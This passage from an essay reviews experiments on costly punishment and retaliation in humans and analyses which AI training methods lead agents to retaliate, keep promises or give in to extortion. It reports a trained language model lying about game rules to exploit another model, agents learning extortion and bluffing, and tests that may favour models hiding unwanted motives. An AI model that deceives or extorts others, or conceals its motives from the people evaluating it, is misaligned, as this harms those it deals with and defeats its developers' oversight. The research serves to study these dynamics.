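| Earnings, rounds 16–30 | 22.67 | 27.69 | 24.34 |

In the first half, players lost almost exactly as much to fines as they gained from extra contributions. In the second half, players who could not retaliate gained 6.2 tokens from extra contributions and lost 1.2 to fines, which confirms the result of Gächter, Renner and Sefton. Players who could retaliate gained 4.8 and lost 3.2, and their earnings were not significantly higher than those of groups without fines.

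Two groups with long-running feuds accounted for most of the fines that persisted. With only ten groups in each version, the difference in earnings between the two kinds of fines was not statistically significant either, so the experiment gives only a rough estimate of retaliation's average cost. It does suggest that losses from a few feuds can offset much of what the other groups gain. Less visibly, retaliation also led to free riders receiving fewer fines to begin with.

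These games may understate the damage, because every player gets 20 new tokens each round, however much they have lost. Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) give the example of a hunter weakened by punishment. The next day's catch may be smaller, so the whole group eats less, and the day after is worse again. But if hunters never punish anyone, they may all stop hunting.

### Punishing people who contribute

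Retaliation is also one likely reason people fine those who contribute as much as they do or more. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) measured this behaviour in 16 cities. In each city, university students played the four-player game in fixed groups for real money, with ten rounds with fines and ten without. The 1,120 students were of similar age and mostly middle-class, and they didn't learn who had fined them.

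Students in different cities punished free riders fairly similarly, but they differed widely in antisocial punishment, which means fining people who contributed at least as much as the punisher. Students in Boston almost never did this. In some other cities, students fined such people as harshly as they fined free riders. The table lists the cities from least to most antisocial punishment and gives the average contribution in each, out of 20 tokens.

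| City | Without fines | With fines | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 | +8.1 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 | +6.6 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 | +5.9 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 | +6.9 |
| Bonn | 9.2 | 14.5 | +5.3 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | +6.2 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 | +0.3 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 | +6.8 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 | +1.7 |
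| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 | +2.4 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | +2.0 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 | −0.7 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |

In five cities, fines made no significant difference to contributions. Fines always destroy money, so students in those cities paid to punish others and got little or nothing back. Cities with more antisocial punishment had lower contributions when fines were allowed (rank correlation −0.90), and their free riders responded less to fines (−0.87). A free rider who expects to be fined even after contributing has little reason to start.

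Students who were fined in one round handed out more antisocial fines in the next. This pattern was clear in seven cities, weaker in two and not significant in the other seven. Some students may have wanted to push people to contribute still more, and others may have wanted to get ahead or resented people whose generosity made them look bad.

Herrmann and colleagues then compared punishment in each city with two measures of the surrounding society. One came from a survey that asked residents how justified it is to evade taxes, claim benefits fraudulently or dodge fares. The other was an index of the rule of law, based on the quality of the police, courts and contract enforcement and on the likelihood of crime. Antisocial punishment was harsher where people tolerated cheating more and where the rule of law was weaker. Students punished free riders more in countries where people condemned cheating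 more strongly, but the rule of law had no clear effect on this punishment.

The causes are harder to identify. Weak courts may teach people to take revenge for themselves, but countries with weak courts differ from others in many ways, and 16 student samples are too few to separate the effects of these differences. Cities whose students contributed little in the first round, before anyone had been fined, also had more antisocial punishment later, so low cooperation came first. But within the same city, groups with more antisocial punishment still contributed less in rounds 2 to 10, even after the researchers adjusted for each group's first-round contributions.

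### Burning other people's money

Some people destroy others' earnings even when there is no contribution to enforce. In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, Zizzo and Oswald (2001) let people give up some of their own money to "burn" other players' money. Groups of four started with nearly equal sums and gambled with them, and two players in each group received extra money, which everyone knew about (Reason 2002). According to innovations-report's *New Research Shows Just How Much We Hate Winners*, 62 per cent of participants burned some of the others' money, although they did so anonymously. In most cases, burning fell by less than 10 per cent when its price rose by 10 per cent.

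In *Fear the evil eye*, a follow-up by Zizzo, almost half of the participants burned money, eliminating about 23 per cent of the others' earnings.

The victims had done nothing wrong, but some had been luckier than others, which may explain much of the burning. In the follow-up, about three in four participants seemed to care how equally the money was divided among the other players. Abbink and Sadrieh (2009) ran a purer test, the "joy of destruction" game, in which people could destroy a partner's earnings without material gain. Participants destroyed much more when the partner could not tell whether a person or chance was responsible.

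Burning money brings in no contributions, so it is a pure loss to the group. It also matters in games with fines, because a rule that lets contributors fine free riders gives the same power to people who would burn money anyway.

### Which conditions matter most?

Results in the experiment by Alsobay and colleagues varied widely around the averages. Fines raised earnings from 0.56 to 0.80 on the scale described above in the most favourable group of similar conditions, and cut them from 0.78 to 0.44 in the least favourable. The second wave, which repeated each game 8 to 12 times, produced a similar range.

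The researchers trained a statistical model on the first wave and used it to predict earnings in the second. Communication mattered most to the predictions. Scrambling the information about which groups could chat raised the model's error by 60 per cent, more than three times the effect of scrambling any other feature. Fines worked better in groups that could chat, perhaps because players could agree on what each should contribute and who deserved a fine. Fines also worked better when players could reward each other.

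In the online experiment, longer games helped only if players could chat. This is hard to reconcile with the second half of the Melbourne experiment, where fines without retaliation left players better off even though they could not communicate. Group size may partly explain the difference. The Melbourne groups had four members and those of Gächter, Renner and Sefton had three, while the online groups had up to 20. Smaller groups can probably settle on a norm more easily without talking. Longer games seem to help when they give a group time to agree, but time alone may not be enough.

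Fines also have to fall on people who are actually free riding. Ambrus and Greiner (2011) ran long games in which players sometimes received wrong information about each other's contributions. Ordinary fines then lowered earnings, even in the long run. Very severe fines left players about as well off as no fines, because the extra cooperation only offset the damage the fines did. Mistakes are more likely when there are more people to misjudge. If each contribution has a 10 per cent chance of looking like free riding, a group of four honest contributors will see at least one apparent free rider in 34 per cent of rounds.

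When players saw contributions accurately, harsher fines raised both contributions and earnings. Alsobay and colleagues varied a fine's cost to the punisher and its harm to the target separately, between 1 and 4 coins, and found that the ratio of the two hardly helped to predict whether fines would raise earnings. They say their model may have missed an effect, and there is reason to expect one, since a fine that costs the punisher less relative to its harm should deter more for the same money. Still, the evidence that fines should be cheap and harsh is weaker than the evidence that they should be aimed accurately, and a harsh fine does more damage when it hits the wrong person or starts a feud.

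Researchers are not good at combining such conditions in their heads. In the same study, 53 academics and 500 laypeople predicted the results of the second wave. The academics' average forecast was no better than the laypeople's, and both were barely better than guessing the overall average every time. None of the 553 people beat the model. The effects of the conditions are hard to separate in a meta-analysis, which pools earlier studies, because those studies also differ in their participants and procedures.

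### Outside the laboratory

The philosopher Francesco Guala argued in 2012 that experiments show people are willing to punish at their own expense, but not that such punishment sustains cooperation in real communities. He noted that reports from small-scale societies mostly describe gossip, ridicule and exclusion, which do little harm to the people who use them. When a group does use harsher measures, its members usually act together, so no one bears the whole burden or faces the target alone. *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* and similar experiments instead let one person pay to impose a fine that destroys wealth.

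*An Evolutionary Perspective on the Long-Term Efficiency of Costly Punishment* (2012) draws the opposite lesson from fieldwork on hunter-gatherers and on communities that share natural resources. It argues that partnerships backed by a threat of punishment should do better over time than those without one, even if punishment looks wasteful in standard experiments. The two positions are closer than they seem, because a credible threat can keep people cooperating for years while producing few punishments for an anthropologist to record. The rarity of costly punishment therefore doesn't show whether the threat of it matters, since people may also cooperate for other reasons.

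Field evidence on retaliation is closer to the laboratory results. Engelmann and Nikiforakis cite a 2012 field experiment in which fear of retaliation deterred people from confronting strangers who broke social norms. They suggest that such problems help explain why groups give the power to punish to a few members, such as the police or a department head. Herrmann and colleagues see antisocial punishment as a reason for modern states to discourage private revenge. Their results also suggest that private punishment works best where courts and police already work well, so it may be least useful where people have nothing else to rely on.

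Real penalties can also be less wasteful than laboratory fines. *Why humans punish* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study of two very different societies in which people wanted offenders to replace what they had taken and pay something extra as a deterrent. Compensation moves money from the offender to the victim, whereas the 3 tokens in a laboratory fine disappear. If the target's 3 tokens went to the other players, a fine would cost the group 1 token instead of 4, and raising contributions by less than 2 tokens would be enough to make up for it.

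Anonymity limits what the experiments can show about punishers. Experimenters hide people's identities to stop reputation from affecting the results, so punishers pay the full cost of punishing without becoming known as people to leave alone. The low earnings of punishers in Boston are therefore weak evidence of how a bad temper affects someone's fortunes in a village where everyone knows about it. Mohammed Alsobay's co-author Abdullah Almaatouq is cautious about applying even the largest experiment directly. In MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026), he warns of a large gap between these games and settings such as vaccination or recycling, and advises policymakers to run experiments in the setting they care about.

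## Which AI training methods select whole policies?

If evolution favoured people's readiness to punish, it did so over whole lifetimes, while AI training usually scores much shorter stretches of behaviour. Whether training makes an agent more or less likely to retaliate depends on whether those scores include the benefit of deterring attacks.

### The two effects of retaliating more often

Suppose an agent retaliates against an attack with probability t. As in the deterrence model, the attack costs the agent L, and retaliating costs it a further c. Let A(t) be the chance of an attack, which can depend on t because attackers may know how often the agent retaliates. The agent's expected return per encounter is

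V(t) = −A(t)(L + tc)

The slope of this expression shows whether retaliating slightly more often would help. By the product rule, it is

V′(t) = −A′(t)(L + tc) − A(t)c

The first part is the deterrence term. A′(t) is the rate at which the chance of an attack changes as t rises. If retaliation deters attackers, A′(t) is negative, which makes the whole term positive. The second part is the extra c that the agent loses when an attack comes anyway.

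Suppose attackers differ in how much risk they accept. All of them attack an agent that never retaliates, none attack one that always does, and the share that attacks falls linearly in between, so A(t) = 1 − t. With L = 6, c = 2 and t = 0.5, the deterrence term is 7 and the cost term is −1. Training that follows the full slope of +6 makes the agent retaliate more and more, until it always does and nobody attacks. Training that leaves out the deterrence term follows a slope of −1, so the agent retaliates less and less, until every encounter brings an attack and it loses 6 each time.

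Promises work the same way. In the earlier trust game, the trustee receives 15 dollars and has promised to return half. Let k be the probability that the trustee keeps the promise, and suppose the partner hands over the money with the same probability. The trustee then expects k(15 − 7.5k) dollars. At k = 0.5, increasing k raises this payoff at a rate of 11.25 through greater trust and lowers it at a rate of 3.75 because the trustee returns money more often. If training treats the partner's trust as fixed, it includes only the loss and teaches the trustee to cheat.

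### Why policy gradients count only the cost

Policy gradient methods let an agent try acts partly at random, then make the acts that led to higher scores more likely. Suppose the agent above goes through 100 encounters with t = 0.5, and attackers strike in 50 of them. The agent retaliates in about 25, scoring −8 each time, and does not retaliate in the other 25, scoring −6. In the 50 peaceful encounters it scores 0, but it makes no choice about retaliating, so training has no act to reinforce. In these samples, retaliation therefore scores 2 points lower than restraint. Since the choice arises in half of all encounters, training follows a slope of −1, which equals the cost term.

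This happens even if the attackers know t and respond to it every time. A higher t would have made more encounters peaceful, but no single act of retaliation made any encounter peaceful.

A policy gradient takes into account reactions that come later in the same episode. If an episode contains two encounters with the same attacker, training can reinforce retaliating in the first because this prevents the second attack. In the last encounter, retaliating only lowers the agent's reward. An agent that can tell which encounter is the last learns to punish as a deterrent, retaliating early and stopping at the end. An agent that can't tell may learn a general habit of retaliating, which could carry over to cases where it deters nobody.

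Announcing a threat is also an action within the episode. If attackers stay away after hearing the threat, training reinforces announcing it while still discouraging retaliation. This will probably produce an agent that bluffs, at least until attackers learn to ignore its threats.

Policy gradients slowly remove a threat that works, because attackers rarely test it. At t = 0.99 the cost term is −0.02, a fiftieth of its size at t = 0.5. An agent that starts training with a strong habit of retaliating, perhaps from imitating people, could keep it for a long time. Once the habit weakens, attackers return, the cost term grows, and training removes the rest faster.

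### Value learning when the environment responds to the policy

A value-based learner estimates the future score each act will bring in each situation. It usually takes the act with the highest estimate but sometimes explores others. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what such learners do when results depend directly on the policy as well as on the act.

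Bell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that randomly chooses each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers can't tell which it has chosen, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day. Careful days bring fewer accidents and somewhat longer journeys, and the results favour careful driving. But once many careful cars are on the road, other drivers learn that these cars give way, and they start cutting in front of them. Journeys become much longer, and careful driving loses part of its safety benefit. Bell and colleagues cite real reports of drivers bullying timid automated cars.

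Their main example comes from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. An agent can take only an opaque box, or take both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both.

In the version that Bell and colleagues use, the payoffs are smaller and the predictor responds to x, the probability that the agent takes one box. Taking one box pays 10x on average and taking both pays 10x + 5. The policy as a whole earns

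x · 10x + (1 − x)(10x + 5) = 5 + 5x

so the best policy is always to take one box, which earns 10. But whatever x is, a learner that compares the two acts finds that taking both pays 5 more. It takes both more and more often, and ends up earning 5.

Bell and colleagues proved that any policy a value-based learner settles on must be ratifiable, meaning that every act the agent takes under the policy has the highest expected score given that the agent is already following it. The proof assumes that the learner eventually takes the acts it rates highest and that its ratings become accurate. If another act scored higher under the policy, the learner would eventually rate that act higher and switch to it. Always taking one box is not ratifiable, because an agent with that policy would get 15 instead of 10 by taking both.

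Never retaliating is ratifiable in the deterrence example, because an agent under constant attack loses 6 per attack if it does nothing and 8 if it retaliates. Always retaliating can persist only if attacks stop altogether, because the theorem covers only situations that keep coming up. An agent that occasionally tries not retaliating will attract some attacks, learn from them that it loses less that way, and drift towards never retaliating.

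There are exceptions. A learner that stops exploring may never find out that taking both boxes pays more, and may keep taking one. In some games the ratifiable policy is also the best one. For instance, some value-based learners playing rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows their policy learn to mix the three moves equally. In other games, learners never settle on any policy. Bell and colleagues left policy gradients for later research, but those methods have the same difficulty with Newcomb's problem, because sampled acts always favour taking both boxes by 5. The researchers contrast their results with earlier work on learners that assign values to whole policies and usually find the best one they consider.

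A separate line of research draws a similar distinction. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies agents whose deployment changes their environment. A performatively optimal policy scores highest after the environment has responded to it, while a performatively stable policy is only the best choice in the environment it has produced. According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), earlier methods aimed only for a stable policy, because they retrained the agent repeatedly with the environment held fixed each time.

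In the deterrence example, a developer who sees attacks in half of all encounters and treats that rate as fixed would train the agent never to retaliate. Attackers would then strike every time, and further retraining would change nothing. The agent would keep losing 6 per encounter, when it could have lost nothing.

### Scoring altered copies of an agent

Evolution strategies score whole agents instead of comparing acts. The trainer makes several copies of an agent, changes the parameters of each copy slightly at random, and scores every copy. The original's parameters then move towards the changes that did well:

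θ ← θ + α · (1/N) · Σ Zₙεₙ

Here θ stands for the parameters, α for the step size, N for the number of copies, εₙ for the random change to copy n, and Zₙ for that copy's score relative to the average.

Suppose one copy retaliates with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4, and attackers learn about each copy. The tougher copy loses 2.88 per encounter and the milder one 4.08. Dividing the tougher copy's advantage of 1.2 by the 0.2 difference in probability gives a slope of +6, the full slope. Now suppose attackers can't tell the copies from the original and strike half the time. The tougher copy loses 3.6 and the milder one 3.4, which gives a slope of −1. The same algorithm therefore trains the agent to retaliate more in the first case and less in the second, depending on whether attackers can learn about each copy before the trainer scores it.

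Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied evolution strategies to language models with billions of parameters, using only 30 copies at a time. One test asked models to combine given numbers into an expression equal to a target. Evolution strategies raised one model's accuracy from 8.1 to 61.2 per cent, compared with 51.3 per cent for the best policy gradient result. The model has no one to deter in this kind of puzzle, because no one reacts to its policy. But *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes evolution strategies as an attractive alternative to reinforcement learning, and developers may later use them on tasks with opponents.

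The method can also reward a connection between separate behaviours. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses it because the score depends on how a model's direct answer relates to a second answer about its own knowledge. A trainer could similarly give a single score to a model's threat in one conversation and its response to an attack in another.

Even when scores include deterrence, training that changes the policy in small steps can miss the benefit of retaliating. Suppose the agent retaliates with probability t and only a share p of attackers can see its policy, so A(t) = 1 − pt. In the deterrence model, always retaliating beats never retaliating if p exceeds 1/4. But at t = 0 the slope is pL − c, so a small increase in t helps only if p exceeds 1/3. At p = 0.3, an agent that never retaliates loses 6, one that retaliates a tenth of the time loses about 6.01, and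 one that always retaliates loses 5.6. As t increases from 0, losses rise until t reaches 1/6 and then fall. Training would have to start with an agent that already retaliates fairly often, or try out copies that differ widely from each other.

### An outer loop around an act-level learner

Population-based training combines both kinds of optimization. Several learners train in parallel with an ordinary method, and an outer loop regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In the deterrence example, the ordinary method might push every learner towards less retaliation while the outer loop keeps copying the learners that attackers have learned to avoid.

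Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether an outer loop of this kind changes behaviour. Each agent played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered its current reward by 0.5 and raised its next reward by 1. The inner learner was a policy gradient method that counted only the current reward, so it should have learned to defect. Without the outer loop, it almost always did. With the outer loop and a large population, agents often cooperated, although the reward was the same. Larger populations and shorter intervals between replacements made cooperation more common.

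Agents sometimes cooperated even when the outer loop ran after every move, so a longer scoring span can't fully explain the cooperation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that an agent cooperating now probably also cooperated on its last move, so its current reward tends to be high. The same correlation affected a simple value-based learner with no outer loop, which kept cooperating in three of five runs. Algorithms that in theory evaluate only single acts can therefore sometimes favour a policy for its wider effects.

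The researchers also rotated the learners through different copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one agent's cooperation went to the next agent to arrive. In most cases, cooperation fell to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. But with ten learners and a replacement after every move, agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. Rotation also did not work well in a simulated news recommender. To avoid selecting for a threatening reputation, a developer could similarly try moving agents to new opponents before the previous opponents' reactions affect the agents' scores.

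### Opponents that learn

In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the agent and changes as training continues. If the agent retaliates, the copy can learn to attack less. But this benefit comes in later games, and the usual update gives the earlier retaliation no credit for it. Bell and colleagues show that for value-based learners, this means a policy in a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy is ratifiable exactly when the two policies form a Nash equilibrium. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, the only such equilibrium is mutual defection.

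*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) uses self-play to train language models, sometimes against stored earlier versions of the same agent. In the basic form of the method, an update counts the agent's own rewards from the rest of the game. These rewards reflect how the opponent responds to a move in the next round, but not how the opponent changes its play in later games because of what it learned in this one.

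Opponent shaping adds this missing effect. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* describes its development. LOLA, an early method from 2018, calculates how the opponent's next learning step depends on the agent's policy and includes that dependence in the agent's own update. In the deterrence example, this restores the part of the deterrence term that comes from the attackers' next learning step.

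A later method, M-FOS, treats each whole game as one move in a longer game. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) contrasts M-FOS, which scores the agent over many of the opponent's learning steps, with methods that look only one step ahead. M-FOS can use an evolutionary algorithm, but according to *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), a policy gradient also works if the update comes after a trial of several games. How much play a score covers therefore matters more than the choice between evolution and gradients.

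Piche and colleagues adapted another shaping method, Advantage Alignment, whose formula comes close to writing retaliation into the update. An advantage measures how much better or worse a result is than expected. Leaving aside the discount on later rewards, the formula reinforces an act in proportion to

a + βbS

where a is the agent's own advantage from the act, b is the opponent's, S is the sum of the agent's earlier advantages in the game, and β is a weight that the trainer chooses. Take an act that costs the agent 1 and the opponent 3, with β = 1. If the agent has recently done badly and S is −2, the total is −1 + 6 = 5, so training reinforces the harmful act. If S is +2, the total is −1 − 6 = −7, and training discourages it. The trainer needs to know the opponent's advantages during training, but the finished agent doesn't.

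Ordinary policy gradients can have a similar effect if opponents learn within a game. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents in 100-round games against a wide range of opponents without telling them whom they faced. The agents learned to infer an opponent's strategy and adapt to it during the game. A player facing such an agent can change its behaviour within a single scored game, so an ordinary update to that player's policy takes in part of the benefit of being tough or reliable.

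### How developers train language models now

Most reinforcement learning of language models offers no such opportunity. Mathematics and programming tasks have no opponent, and the score depends on the answer or on test results. Piche and colleagues point out that when other agents are present, developers usually train as if those agents were part of a fixed environment. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, call this kind of training retrospective, because it improves the policy on past data even though other agents may behave differently in future. They note that it starts from a model trained to predict text but doesn't use that model's ability to predict what others will do next.

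Reputation usually takes longer to form than a training episode lasts. If suppliers learn over several months that a company's negotiating agent always gives in, they will ask for more. But if training scores each negotiation separately, their higher demands become part of the environment, and the agent learns to give in again.

| Training method | What each score covers | When opponents' reactions to the policy count |
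|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | Acts and later rewards in one episode | When opponents respond to acts within the episode |
| Value learning | Each act and the rewards that follow | When opponents respond to acts within the episode |
| Evolution strategies | One altered copy of the agent | When opponents learn about that copy before scoring ends |
| Population-based training | One learner's results over an interval | When opponents learn about that learner before replacement |
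| Self-play | Acts and later rewards in one game | When the copy responds within the game |
| Opponent shaping | Acts and their effect on the opponent's learning | Always, as far ahead as the method looks |
| Current language-model training | An answer or a completed task | Rarely, since most tasks have no opponent |

### Extortion without a spoken threat

An agent that learns from the consequences of separate acts can also be easy to exploit. In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano described "implicit extortion", in which the extorter never makes a threat but does some harm whenever the target doesn't do what the extorter wants. The target learns from experience that complying works better.

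In Christiano's example, the extorter demands 100 dollars at a time. If the target refuses, the extorter spends 500 dollars to cause it 150 dollars' worth of trouble. Paying is cheaper for the target, so it learns to pay during training. If it still refuses one demand in ten because it is exploring, then over ten demands the extorter collects 900 dollars and spends 500 on punishment, for a profit of 400.

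The extorter would break even if the target refused one demand in six, and would lose money if the target refused more often. A firm policy of refusing would therefore give a calculating extorter a reason to stop. But each refusal costs the target 50 dollars more than paying, and the target learns from this difference. It benefits from fewer demands only after the extorter has noticed the policy and changed its plans. Christiano argues that this usually takes longer than the target takes to adjust its policy, so the target can't learn that refusing leads to fewer demands.

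An extorter that relies on punishment loses a lot at first, because an untrained target refuses most demands. Christiano suggests that the extorter could begin with rewards, such as paying the target 20 dollars whenever it sends 10. Once the target sends money regularly, the extorter can gradually cut the rewards and introduce punishments. Planning with a learned model of the world may not protect the target, because it may correctly predict that refusal leads to harm and still not realise that the harm depends on someone expecting it to give in.

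One commenter argued that learning to pay an extorter is no different from learning to carry an umbrella. Christiano replied that rain falls whether or not people carry umbrellas, while an extorter does harm because they expect it to change the target's behaviour. An agent that doesn't make this distinction treats extortion, like rain, as something its own behaviour doesn't affect.

People are harder to exploit in this way because tendencies such as vindictiveness make them resist even when resisting leaves them worse off. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes experiments in which some players respond to an unfair partner by making both players worse off, which can persuade the partner to stop. According to Christiano, evolution is also hard to extort, because an extorter would have to plan over many generations of its target. He notes that people do something like this to bacteria. When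 bacteria develop resistance to one antibiotic, doctors take extra trouble to wipe them out with another, which makes resistance less likely to spread.

A different commenter asked what this meant for the view that people are themselves reinforcement learners. Christiano answered that if they are, a carefully constructed reward function must account for much of their behavior. A developer could likewise give an AI agent a tendency like vindictiveness by changing its reward. If the agent in his example got a bonus worth more than 50 dollars for refusing an extorter, ordinary act-level training would teach it to refuse.

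*Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) analyses how an overseer's scoring can have this effect. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 90 per cent of the time, and the overseer sees which boxes the agent takes but not how much money it gets. If the overseer bases the reward on how much money it expects the agent got, given that choice, taking one box earns 900,000 and taking both earns 101,000, so an agent that wants reward will take one box. If the overseer instead sees the money and rewards that amount, the agent's choice depends on its own way of making decisions.

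Human or AI graders could do something similar for retaliation by scoring a refusal according to what a reputation for refusing usually brings. The reward would then include the value of deterrence, so training would not have to discover it. Agents could also learn to retaliate by imitation. Macé and colleagues point out that an agent trained to copy people who often retaliate at a loss may acquire the motive along with the behaviour.

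### Developers choosing between versions

Developers also act as a slow outer loop when they decide which versions of a model to release, improve or withdraw. If the company with the negotiating agent switches to a tougher version and keeps it because suppliers now ask for less, it has selected a policy partly by how others reacted to it. A carmaker could similarly switch to a more assertive driving policy after finding that other drivers take advantage of its careful cars.

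Developers test a model in ways that its training did not reward, and use the results to decide whether to deploy it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that past discussion has paid too little attention to this process. A model that cares only about its training reward might do well in training and still fail these tests. Models that want to be deployed may pass more easily, so the tests can also favour models that hide unwanted motives.

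This outer loop is weak compared with training itself. Picking the best of 16 versions is equivalent to making four yes-or-no choices, whereas training adjusts a model many thousands of times. Developers also compare versions on accuracy, price and many other qualities besides how they handle conflict, and they run most of their tests before outsiders can react. Macé and colleagues add that other agents may react little to a change in an AI's disposition, because they can't tell what its goals are or have already committed themselves. In the formula, either would bring A′(t) closer to zero.

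Selection may also explain only part of what a model does. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that current models still behave much as their training on human text would suggest, and often never try behaviour that reinforcement learning would have rewarded. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that the behavioral selection model leaves out how an AI's own reflection might change its motives. An agent that thinks about its reputation could decide to keep a promise against its immediate interests, even if training had never rewarded it for doing so.

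Developers probably have more influence when they respond deliberately. A company that sees customers exploiting its agent can reward toughness in the next round of training, rather than wait for a tougher version to turn up by chance. The score for every episode then reflects a few months of experience with customers.

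## What dispositions emerge when AI agents are trained in games?

Agents should learn to retaliate when their scores include opponents' reactions, and to stop retaliating when the scores leave those reactions out. Most experiments on this use the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which a player can punish a defection only by defecting in return. In the usual version, two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

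An agent loses no points in the round when it punishes in this game, because defecting against a player who is about to defect earns 1 point and cooperating earns 0. An agent that answers defection with defection is punishing, but it may only be trying to earn points. A vengeful agent, or one bound by its threats, would also punish in the last round even if doing so lowered its own score.

### Early experiments with small networks

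Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to teach small neural networks to defect in every round. Piche and colleagues recount that in 2018, agents trained with LOLA, a method that accounts for the opponent's next learning step, learned tit-for-tat instead. They cooperated in the first round and then copied the other player's last move. These agents punished defection, but this doesn't show what they would do if punishing lost them points.

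In 2022, M-FOS, which scores an agent over many of its opponent's learning steps, produced extortion, a strategy William Press and Freeman Dyson had described ten years earlier. Mutual defection brings each player 1 point a round, and the extorter's gain above that is always a fixed multiple of the opponent's. To gain three times as much, the extorter can cooperate with probability 11/13 after both players cooperated, 1/2 after it cooperated alone, 7/26 after it defected alone, and 0 after both defected. If the opponent always cooperates, this extorter cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and earns 3.73 points a round, while the opponent earns 1.91. An opponent that never cooperates ends up with 1 point a round.

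A learner that tries to raise its own score therefore learns to cooperate and accept the smaller share. The extorter punishes anything less than full cooperation by defecting, but defecting also earns it points, so this isn't evidence that it wants to punish for its own sake. Piche and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Segura, Hailes and Musolesi in which language models also steered their opponents into outcomes that the models could exploit.

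In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021), McAvoy and colleagues let selection act on learning rules. Two learners who each pursue only their own payoff often do badly together. When selection acted on long-run payoffs, selfish learning was unstable in most of the classical two-player games, and selection favoured rules that also took the other player's payoff into account. This is selection of a preference at the level of whole policies, as in Güth's models. A learner that dislikes unequal payoffs may reduce the payoff of an opponent who gets ahead, so it can punish without any wish for revenge. The result is for repeated games and does not show what these learners would do in a last encounter.

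In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster et al., 2022), agents foraged for berries, including a poisonous kind whose effects were delayed. Agents learned to avoid the poisonous berries better when eating them was taboo, meaning that other agents punished those who ate them. Adding a taboo on a harmless berry improved the group's results further, because it gave agents more practice in enforcing rules. But the game directly rewarded agents for punishing those who broke a taboo. Act-level optimization is enough to produce such punishment, which would probably stop if the reward were removed.

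### Ordinary training makes language models greedy

Language models have learned from human text and often cooperate before any training in games. Piche and colleagues tested whether this tendency would survive reinforcement learning, using three games of ten rounds each. In the first, the prisoner's dilemma, they called the moves A and B and never named the game, so that models couldn't just repeat what they had read about it.

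In the second game, two players divide hats, books and balls. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 points to a player, and the players value at least one kind differently. Both know all the values. They state at the same time how many of each item they want. If their requests for an item add up to more than there is, each player gets a share in proportion to their request.

The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. They split 10 coins, each worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message and says how many coins they want, and then they see each other's hands. If the player with the winning hand always gets every coin, that player earns 100 points in a round and the other earns 0, so each averages 50 as the hands change. If both always ask for all 10 coins, each gets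 5, which are worth 50 points to one player and 5 to the other, or 27.5 on average.

The researchers trained small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with a version of GRPO that rewarded each player for its own points. Every model became greedy in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models cooperated at first and then drifted into constant defection. In the second game, they asked for as much as possible of every item, including items worth more to the other player. In Trust-and-Split, they told the truth about their hands but still asked for all the coins. Because the models defected whatever their partners did, their defection wasn't punishment, and the training didn't produce a disposition to punish.

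Training in games has produced agents that take advantage of others. Piche and colleagues trained a small Qwen model against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that they set to reason only briefly. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to win at the larger one's expense. Sometimes it lied about the rules. When it held scissors and GPT-OSS-120B held rock, it would say that scissors beat rock and that GPT-OSS-120B should therefore ask for fewer coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. GPT-5 nano, another OpenAI model, accepted the same kind of lie, though the researchers ran that experiment only once.

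### Advantage Alignment teaches reciprocity

Piche and colleagues then used Advantage Alignment, which reinforces harming the opponent after a bad spell and helping it after a good one. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters this way eight times for each game. The table gives average points per round, with the score of the agent named first listed first. The cooperators in the second game follow a fixed rule, while those in Trust-and-Split learned to cooperate because their trainers rewarded them for both players' points.

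| Players | Dividing items | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Cooperator and greedy agent | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment agent and greedy agent | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and cooperator | 134 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |

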